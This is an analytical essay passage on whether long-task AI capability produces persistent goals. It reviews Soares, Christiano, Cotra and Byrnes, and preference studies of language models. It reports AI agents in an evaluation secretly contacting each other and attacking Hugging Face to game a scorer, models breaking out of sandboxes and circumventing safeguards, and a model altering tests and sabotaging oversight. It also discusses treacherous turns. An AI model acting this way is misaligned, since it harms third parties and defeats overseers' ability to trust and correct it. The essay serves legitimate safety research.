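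This is close to what Soares had described, because the model treated a restriction as another obstacle. It doesn't fit his description perfectly, because the target came from written instructions and the model's mistake was to follow the benchmark's instructions instead of its user's. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs. After it trained the model to remember them better, the model stayed within its limits for longer. So at least part of the problem was that the model had lost track of what the user wanted.

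OpenAI paused internal use of the model, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. On 20 July 2026, it reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards since restoring access. But this report covered internal use, and a much larger failure had happened in an evaluation earlier that month.

On 8 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test of their ability to exploit weaknesses in software. Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, managed to contact one another. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran on several models, including one that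 the investigators describe as highly persistent. Greenblatt had disputed Soares's claim in 2023.

The agents attacked Hugging Face because they wanted a passing score, and many were confident that they couldn't get one honestly. According to the investigators, the agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, and only secondarily to find answers. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but they joined in because they thought it would help them and the others to cheat.

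In *Ajeya Cotra*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview about the investigation, Cotra added that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat that would have worked. They didn't use it because they believed the scorer would also check how they had reached the answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, but the agents spent the next five days trying to get around one.

This shows how far the agents' aim had moved from the task. An agent that wanted to exploit the software as instructed would have had nothing left to do after proof that this was impossible, but an agent that wanted to pass still had plenty to try. The agents' persistence had limits. While some risked their own scores to gather information that would help the others, at least one backed out because the benefit seemed too small for the risk.

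The investigators had six days at OpenAI and over a thousand transcripts. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part, to read most of the transcripts. Cotra said that they would have struggled to notice if it had hidden the worst findings, but that they didn't think it had. Written reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to an agent's aims, but here the agents' reasoning and their actions over several days point to the same aim.

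### Whether the persistence came from ability or from training

On one reading, these incidents are what Soares expected. Weak models gave up or repeated the same mistake, stronger ones looked for another way, and the strongest treated even the test's own restrictions as obstacles to get past. Yudkowsky has made a similar argument about o1, which once worked around broken software to win a security challenge. He thought there was no equally simple version of o1 that would keep trying different approaches to hard questions without also doing things like this.

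Cotra's account of the Hugging Face incident partly supports him. OpenAI's own report indicates that training had rewarded some of the habits involved, such as breaking out of a sandbox. But Cotra argued that training could not have rewarded the whole plan, because the agents had never attacked Hugging Face in training. In her view, they must have used a general ability to plan, much as people run for the Senate using abilities that evolved for other purposes.

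The other reading is that developers trained the persistence in, and could have trained it differently. Cotra also said that the agents had been "trained to be very persistent" even when a task looks impossible. Rewarding only success can produce this persistence. In an invented example, a pass earns 1 point, anything else earns 0, and an agent thinks it has a 1% chance of passing if it continues. Continuing earns 0.01 points on average and stopping earns 0, so training will favour continuing, however small the chance of passing.

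Now suppose that developers give 0.2 points for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. An agent that is 95% sure the task is impossible can expect 0.19 points for stopping and saying so, far more than for continuing. The developers would need to know which tasks are impossible to give this reward. In the Hugging Face case, they evidently didn't know, although the test's creators now estimate that 30% to 40% of its problems are impossible. But developers could deliberately include some impossible tasks in training.

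A commenter who disagreed with Yudkowsky expected this kind of training to work without making a model much less useful. He argued that an agent's capability and its refusal to give up need not have the same cause. As evidence, commenters pointed to AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. The professional player Michael Redmond noticed that when AlphaGo was winning, it often gave away points near the end of the game, though never enough to lose. Its training had rewarded winning regardless of the margin, whereas Go programs that learn to win by as much as possible reportedly play ruthlessly.

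The comparison shows that a very strong program can stop trying for more once it has what training rewarded, but not that it would accept failure. AlphaGo eased off because it was already winning, while the agents with impossible tasks could not succeed without cheating.

A better test would be to train two versions of a model on the same long tasks, and also reward one of them for stopping when it can't succeed within the rules. If that version did just as well on the possible tasks, developers could have the ability without the dangerous persistence. If it did much worse, Soares's link would look strong. OpenAI's training to improve its model's memory for instructions is a step in this direction, but the company gave no figures for its effect on performance. Cotra said the investigators couldn't run similar experiments on the agents involved in the attack because OpenAI had shut down the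 main model.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Cotra, suggested that a test about hacking might have made the agents more likely to act criminally. Cotra replied that the investigators had found no particular sign of this. OpenAI had reported another case in which a model broke out of its sandbox during a biology task it couldn't complete because a tool was missing. Whether a task is impossible therefore seems to affect the agents' behavior more than its subject does, though two cases aren't enough to settle this.

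The persistence itself barely helps decide between Soares and Christiano, since Christiano never denied that language models could work around obstacles. If, to use invented figures again, better agents were 95% likely to show more persistence on Soares's view and 90% likely on Christiano's, seeing it would favour Soares by only 1.06 to one.

The goal the agents were pursuing is more informative. Christiano had expected capable systems to want reward or something correlated with it, and Rohin Shah made a similar prediction in a June 2026 interview. He said companies were running reinforcement learning over periods of a week at most, so models would naturally learn to grab short-term reward and not develop ambitious long-term goals. The agents' interest in the scorer fits both predictions well.

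Shah's prediction fits less well with how long the agents were willing to spend. According to Cotra, earlier models that cheated usually did so over minutes, or at most a few hours, whereas some of these agents' projects might have taken weeks to succeed. The agents also worked on getting things that might be useful later, such as better internet access.

Patel wondered why a model would care about its score in an evaluation, since only scores in training change it. Cotra answered that a model that tried hard only when it believed it was in training would be useless to customers, so its developers would retrain it until it tried hard everywhere. On this account, commercial pressure selects for models that keep pursuing success outside training. What earned points in training determines whether they pursue what the user meant by success or only what a scorer would accept.

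## From carrying out a task to pursuing goals of its own

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still, in a sense, working on an assignment, even though their aim had shifted to getting a passing score. People who worry about advanced AI usually expect capable systems to have goals that outlast any assignment, and to work against anyone who tries to correct them. Even if the long-task claim is true, it doesn't show that they will.

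### The steps in between

To get from success at long tasks to a system that works against people, one has to show five things.

| What has to be true | Main support | How far the support goes |
|---|---|---|
| The system has task wants | The argument from long tasks | Strong for work in an unpredictable world |
| It also has standing wants | Training on reward; the coherence argument | Some from reward; little from coherence, which assumes a system that already cares about outcomes |
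| Its wants differ from what people intended | Soares's example of human evolution; the Hugging Face attack | Shows that this can happen, but not how often or how badly |
| Their scope includes being corrected or switched off | Soares's "just another wrench"; OpenAI's sandbox incidents | Some agents have worked around restrictions, which is close to resisting correction but not the same |
| People can't detect or change them in time | The OpenAI experiment in which a model kept cheating but stopped writing down its intention to | Shows that one way of detecting them can fail |

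Someone can accept the long-task claim and still think the bad outcome unlikely. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a reader is certain that capable systems will have task wants, and gives each of the other four statements an 80% chance of being true if the ones above it are. The chance that all five are true is then 41%. At 50% each, it is about 6%.

The table describes only one route to harm, and a system might do serious damage without any lasting wants. In a separate discussion, one participant argued that an AI could work out afresh in every session that gaining resources or staying switched on would be useful, and that this would be about as dangerous as always wanting to. The other thought the difference was crucial, because if people choose the goal for each session, they can add limits to it, and the worst long-term goals become much easier to avoid. This is a good answer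 as long as the system keeps to the limits, which OpenAI's long-running model did not always do.

### The charge that "want" changes its meaning

Christiano's accusation against Soares was that the argument skips most of these steps by using one word for different things. Written out, the argument he had in mind is:

1. An AI that completes a long task wants to complete it.
2. An AI that wants something will undermine people's tests and safety measures.
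3. An AI that completes long tasks will therefore undermine people's tests and safety measures.

This looks valid, but only because "want" appears in both premises. With the meanings filled in, they become:

1. An AI that completes a long task has a *task want* to complete it.
2. An AI with a *standing want* that people cannot control, and that their tests and safety measures threaten, will undermine those measures.

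Nothing follows from these two statements, because they use "want" in different senses. If it meant "task want" in both, the second premise would be false as a general rule, since many systems drop a task as soon as a user gives them another. The first premise would have no support if it meant "standing want" in both. A translator who finishes a 600-page novel certainly wanted to finish it, but we can't infer that she would have sabotaged a decision by the publisher to drop the book.

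The charge is only partly fair to Soares. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, he treats the idea that an AI may pursue an unintended target as a separate claim. His warning about shutdown concerns an AI that has left training, is growing more capable, and is pursuing neither what its developers trained it to pursue nor what they asked for. He is therefore open about the warning's requirement that the AI's wants differ from the intended ones. But he gives no separate reason to think that those wants would apply when someone tries to switch the system off.

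The argument would work if we added the premise that training a system to get past obstacles in its tasks also makes it treat correction and shutdown as obstacles. Then even wanting only to complete its current task would be enough to cause trouble, because the system would treat a user's new instruction as interference with the old one.

A commenter who tried to reconstruct Soares's reasoning nearly supplied the premise. On this reading, a system that can robustly handle real-world obstacles to a task can also handle the limits people place on it. That is probably true, but it concerns what the system can do, like the locksmith's ability to open every door in the street.

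Another commenter observed that if Soares's claim is trivial, so are its consequences, and that an argument for danger needs substantial assumptions of its own. The commenter started from the premise that a system which succeeds with a certain probability must overcome every obstacle except the rare ones. A system that succeeds 95% of the time can fail at obstacles that arise in up to 5% of attempts. If people cancel one job in 200, the system could accept every cancellation and its success rate would fall by only half a percentage point. A high success rate is therefore evidence that a system resists being stopped only if people often try to stop it.

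Whether the extra premise is true depends largely on how developers treat cancelled jobs in training. Training favours preventing cancellations if a cancelled job scores zero, but not if developers discard cancelled jobs. Greenblatt's six-month project would favour preventing them too if only the final result counted. Because the premise is about particular training methods, someone could test it by varying them.

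### Evolution and birth control

Soares's second claim is that training an AI towards a target X need not produce an AI that wants X. His example is human evolution, which selected people for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly their success in passing on genes, including through relatives. People ended up wanting good meals, warm nights and friends who admired them. For early humans, getting these things usually led to high fitness, so aliens watching them might have said that people acted as though they wanted to maximise it. Then people invented birth control, which made it clear that they had been pursuing those things rather than fitness itself.

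The example shows how two different wants can produce the same behaviour for a very long time. While sex regularly leads to children, an observer who counts only births can't tell a desire for sex from a desire for children. The two desires lead to different behaviour once people can have one without the other. The stuck thermometer revealed the same kind of difference in the thermostat example. An AI's developers are in a similar position to the observer if they have seen it only in situations where the behaviour they rewarded was also the behaviour they wanted.

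One commenter doubted that attentive aliens would have made this mistake. Many ancient cultures tried to prevent pregnancy, and the commenter cited the Kahun Papyrus, an Egyptian medical text from about 1850 BCE with recipes for contraceptives. The commenter was willing to bet that people had tried to have sex without getting pregnant ever since they understood that sex causes pregnancy, and thought the aliens might sometimes have seen infanticide too.

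This is a good objection to the story, but it doesn't weaken Soares's claim. If people were avoiding pregnancy 4,000 years ago, that is further evidence that evolution never gave them a desire for fitness. It does challenge the suggestion that the mismatch stays hidden until the system becomes powerful, because anyone who looked at what people were trying to do could have seen it early. If the Egyptian recipes didn't work, aliens would have had to read them to notice the mismatch, since it wouldn't have shown up in the birth rate. In the same way, developers can learn a lot from a weak model's failed attempts to cheat, provided that they record the attempts as well as the results.

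The comparison with evolution has another weakness. Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could hardly have made them desire it directly. A language model learns roughly what users mean by "fix this program" from its training text, before reinforcement learning starts. Reinforcement learning can then strengthen the intended goal, so a model is more likely to end up pursuing that goal than humans were to end up pursuing fitness. This is still not guaranteed, because the scorer may reward something slightly different.

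Soares also goes further than his example allows when he says that an AI's actual goal is very unlikely to be exactly what its programmers intended. The word "exactly" makes the claim almost certainly true, but also less alarming. If a travel assistant weighs short journeys a little more heavily than its customers do, its goal isn't the intended one, but the worst result is that some customers fly earlier than they'd like. The danger depends on how large the difference is and whether it grows when the system has more options, and the invention of contraceptives shows that it can grow a great deal.

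### Wanting reward

Christiano also expects training to produce wants that nobody chose, but for a different reason. He thinks a system that earns high reward in a wide variety of situations, whether its tasks are long or short, is particularly likely to want the reward itself, something consistently correlated with it, or something that earning reward consistently helped it get during training. He also thought developers were getting evidence about this every time they trained a new language model.

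Training a system on varied tasks rules out narrow explanations of its success. Suppose developers reward a model for correct proofs, polite letters and working programs. Wanting correct proofs would explain the model's proofs but not its letters. Wanting high scores would explain all three, and so would wanting to do what the user asked, as long as the scorer always agrees with the user. These two wants lead to different behaviour only when the scorer makes a mistake, which a model that wants high scores will exploit.

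Christiano described his view as much closer to a tautology than Soares's, and this limits what it can predict. A system that reliably earns reward in many different situations has, by definition, a behavioural want for reward *in those situations*, but it may pursue something else when nobody is scoring it. Christiano's third possibility makes its behaviour there even less certain. A model that wanted to influence elections, say, might work hard for reward during training so that its developers wouldn't change it, and so might a model with nearly any other long-term goal. Good behaviour in training would then reveal almost nothing about the model's goal.

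In principle, an experiment could separate the two views. Developers could train one model on thousands of kinds of minute-long tasks and another on a single kind of month-long project, then give both new work with a faulty scorer. If Christiano is right, the model with the more varied training should be more inclined to exploit the fault. If Soares is right, the model trained on long projects should pursue its target more stubbornly, whatever that target is.

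Researchers have tested whether a model that learns to exploit a faulty scorer behaves worse elsewhere. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI study, used a version of o3-mini, a small reasoning model, that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The automatic grader didn't detect when the model altered the tests its programs were supposed to pass. By the end of training, the model tried to cheat about 80% of the time, while the comparison model almost never did. The researchers also trained GPT-4o on 6,000 artificial examples of programs that changed the tests, skipped them or had the expected answers written in.

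All of these models scored 0% on the study's main test of misalignment. Because the effects might be subtler, the researchers also tested whether the models would deceive people. The models that had learned to cheat did worse on these tests. The cheating version of o3-mini became more likely to sabotage attempts to oversee it, while the comparison model became less likely to.

This is modest evidence for standing wants, since the effects of the cheating went beyond the tasks where it was rewarded. It is weaker evidence that the models wanted reward, because wanting reward doesn't obviously explain deception when there is no score to gain. The models may instead have learned to act like the kind of assistant that cuts corners. The 0% result also shows that even a model that cheats on most of its programming tasks can behave normally in other ways.

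### Preferences that persist across prompts

If a model has standing wants, some sign of them might appear when nobody has given it a goal. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such signs by asking 23 language models to choose between outcomes. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, including "You receive a pet parrot" and one in which AI systems gain the legal right to own property, and asked which of two the model would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers, because a model may favour whichever option comes first.

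They then gave every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for some inconsistency, and chose the values that best fitted the answers:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between two utilities into a probability. Suppose the parrot had an average utility of 1 and a houseplant 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The model should then choose the parrot about 84% of the time. If one set of utilities predicts most of a model's choices, the model's preferences are close to a single ranking.

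This worked better in larger models. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a circle like the diner's pizza toppings, compared with 25% for choices made by tossing a coin. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. The models also seemed to value some situations as means to others. They preferred situations that were likely to lead to a good outcome, and this pattern disappeared when the researchers made the stated probabilities unrealistic.

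Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Other preferences were reassuring, since larger models tended to oppose outcomes involving coercive power more strongly.

Mazeika and colleagues also had models rate futures in which the model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models were more inclined to rate such a future poorly when the original preference was strong. This result comes closest to Soares's worry, but the researchers say it doesn't show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

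None of these tests involves an obstacle, so they don't measure behavioural wants. A film critic may be able to rank 500 films almost without contradiction and still make no effort to see the best of them. A model could also produce a consistent ranking by repeating widely shared opinions from its training text. The researchers suspect that overlapping training data explains why the preferences of larger models resemble one another.

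The rankings are also less fixed than they first appeared. Mazeika and colleagues had checked that they held when the questions were translated into seven languages and reworded. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) instead changed the task surrounding the question. They collected over 1.2 million choices from five models, some made in answer to a question on its own and others made while writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video blog script.

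Across 50 outcomes, the order of categories stayed broadly the same, but the order within a category often changed. The median shift in the rates at which the models traded one outcome for another was a factor of 2.47. If a model treated ten lives in one country as equal to one in another when asked directly, a shift of that size would change the ten to about four or twenty-five. The models' answers varied most on subjective matters that bear on safety, including trade-offs between harms, fairness between groups and self-preservation.

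Trhlik and colleagues also asked the models to compare 15 countries on six traits, from life expectancy to which had "better vibes". Changing the writing task made a significant difference in 37% of 300 comparisons, including 15 of 60 for Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, and 33 of 60 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If more capable models had firmer preferences, one would expect the writing task to make a difference less often for Claude than for Llama.

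Some of these shifts may have little to do with preferences. When the model writes a script for a video blog, it speaks as the user, so it may be choosing whatever suits the user's video. Bare questions have a similar problem, because the model may be choosing whatever suits a survey. Trhlik and colleagues found that the answers to bare questions formed a distinct pattern rather than an average of the others, so there is no obvious reason to treat them as the model's real preferences.

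Other studies find the same sensitivity in different settings. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether models' choices between offers fit a single dollar value for each item. It finds large inconsistencies that depend on the model and on how researchers ask the question. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares models' stated principles with their choices in detailed scenarios, and finds that small changes of context can substantially alter the preference a model expresses. The study used a small set of hand-written prompts and excluded Claude from part of the analysis because it mostly stayed neutral.

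*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these results with the orderly rankings in *Utility Engineering*. It represents a model's choices with several hidden rankings instead of one. A model could then be consistent within any one setting but contradict itself across settings, just as someone might rank holidays differently when travelling with small children than when travelling alone. On this account, a model might have few preferences that hold in every setting.

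### Whether the preferences affect what models do

A model's preference ranking matters more if the model acts on it. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) tested this by having models choose between real tasks, and again found that more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. This supports Mazeika and colleagues' main finding without relying on hypothetical outcomes. But choosing between two tasks is easy, so it doesn't show that a model would make any effort to get the one it prefers.

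*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) comes closer to testing that. The researchers first measured which consequences each of seven models preferred. They then had the models write essays, grant-proposal abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translate from Chinese into English. Each time, a consequence that the model had ranked either high or low depended on its work. Other language models judged the results without being told which consequence was at stake. The seven models did not reliably do better work when it was one they preferred.

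There was room for incentives to improve the results, since other cues in the prompts did change the quality of the work. But the models may not have believed in the consequences. A person who hears that a good translation will save a rainforest might also translate at the usual standard. The judges could also have missed small improvements.

Even so, this is the preference study most relevant to Soares's definition, because working harder for an outcome is part of pursuing it despite obstacles, and the models didn't work harder. The same models may be very persistent once someone gives them a task. At present, there is much better evidence that models pursue assigned tasks, or high scores on them, than that they try to bring about the outcomes they say they prefer.

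### Wants that form and dissolve

Even a system that keeps a want for a while may not act to preserve it. The commenter who described losing interest in daily walks compared such wants to a business that sells apple pies. The business opens when the pies sell for more than the apples and labour cost, and it closes when they no longer do. In a well-functioning economy, "keep this business going" never becomes an aim in its own right. The commenter wondered whether AI systems with longer planning horizons would have goals that similarly form and later dissolve into whatever produced them.

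Someone suggested in reply that the comparison confuses means with ends. People sell pies to earn money, gain status or support their families, and these deeper goals persist. The commenter wasn't convinced that there had to be a fixed set of goals underneath, and another participant said that their own goals for money, status and even family had changed a lot over the years.

In one proposed test, a recruiter offers you a very well-paid job that involves something you find morally repulsive, along with a pill that will stop you from finding it repulsive. You would end up rich and content, but most people would presumably refuse. People tend to protect their moral commitments but let other wants, such as hobbies, fade. Mazeika and colleagues posed a similar choice when they asked models to rate futures in which the models' preferences had reversed. The larger models' dislike of those futures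 might therefore reflect either a drive to preserve their goals or a human-like attachment to certain values. A developer would welcome that attachment if the values were good.

The point about temporary wants weakens the argument that a system with a want will protect it indefinitely, but it is less reassuring about how the system behaves while the want lasts. As the commenter admitted, a system with a temporary goal would still resist most obstacles while the goal was active, just as a pie business does while it is profitable. An agent may stop wanting a passing score when the evaluation ends, but that does little to help a company it attacked on the second day.

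### Byrnes's three ways out

In his review of Soares's post, Byrnes wrote that nothing in it proves that people are doomed. He didn't think Soares had explicitly said it did, but he felt that its tone suggested so. He thought the post shouldn't change the mind of anyone who already knew that agents may work around their programmers as they would any other obstacle, that training can produce unintended goals, and that people are trying to build autonomous agents. He then listed three ways, well known in the field, that an AI could be good at long tasks without causing a disaster.

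One is that an AI wants to act with integrity more than it wants to finish the task. This can fail, as it did with the agents that joined the Hugging Face attack while recognising it as unethical. Part of the difficulty is that training for long tasks may reward persistence thousands of times for each time that integrity would require giving up. Developers could correct this imbalance by adding more situations in which the AI should give up, but they would have to anticipate those situations.

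Byrnes's second possibility is that an AI wants to reach a distant goal, but in a way that never makes a "treacherous turn" look attractive. In a treacherous turn, an AI cooperates while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough to win. He pointed to training that rates an AI's methods instead of its results. Greenblatt's hourly ratings are an example. Byrnes considers the idea sound in principle but doubts it would work in practice. It would also be hard to check whether the training had worked, because developers can't safely give an AI a real chance to seize power, and a capable AI might recognise a fake one.

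The third approach is to avoid building AI systems that pursue long-term goals on their own, for example by using oracles and leaving decisions to people. Byrnes acknowledged the economic and other pressures to build agents, which have so far been stronger than the caution. He thought all three approaches faced plenty of challenges and complained that Soares's post discussed none of them.

Byrnes's review also suggests why a want might be hard to change after developers discover it. Developers like a model to keep what it has learned when they train it on something new. Byrnes thinks that, at least in some scenarios, the same property would make it hard to train a model out of scheming. Developers could measure this difficulty by deliberately giving a small model an unwanted goal, training it on unrelated work for a while, and then seeing how much further training it takes to remove the goal.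 They could repeat the test on larger models to see whether that amount rises with size.
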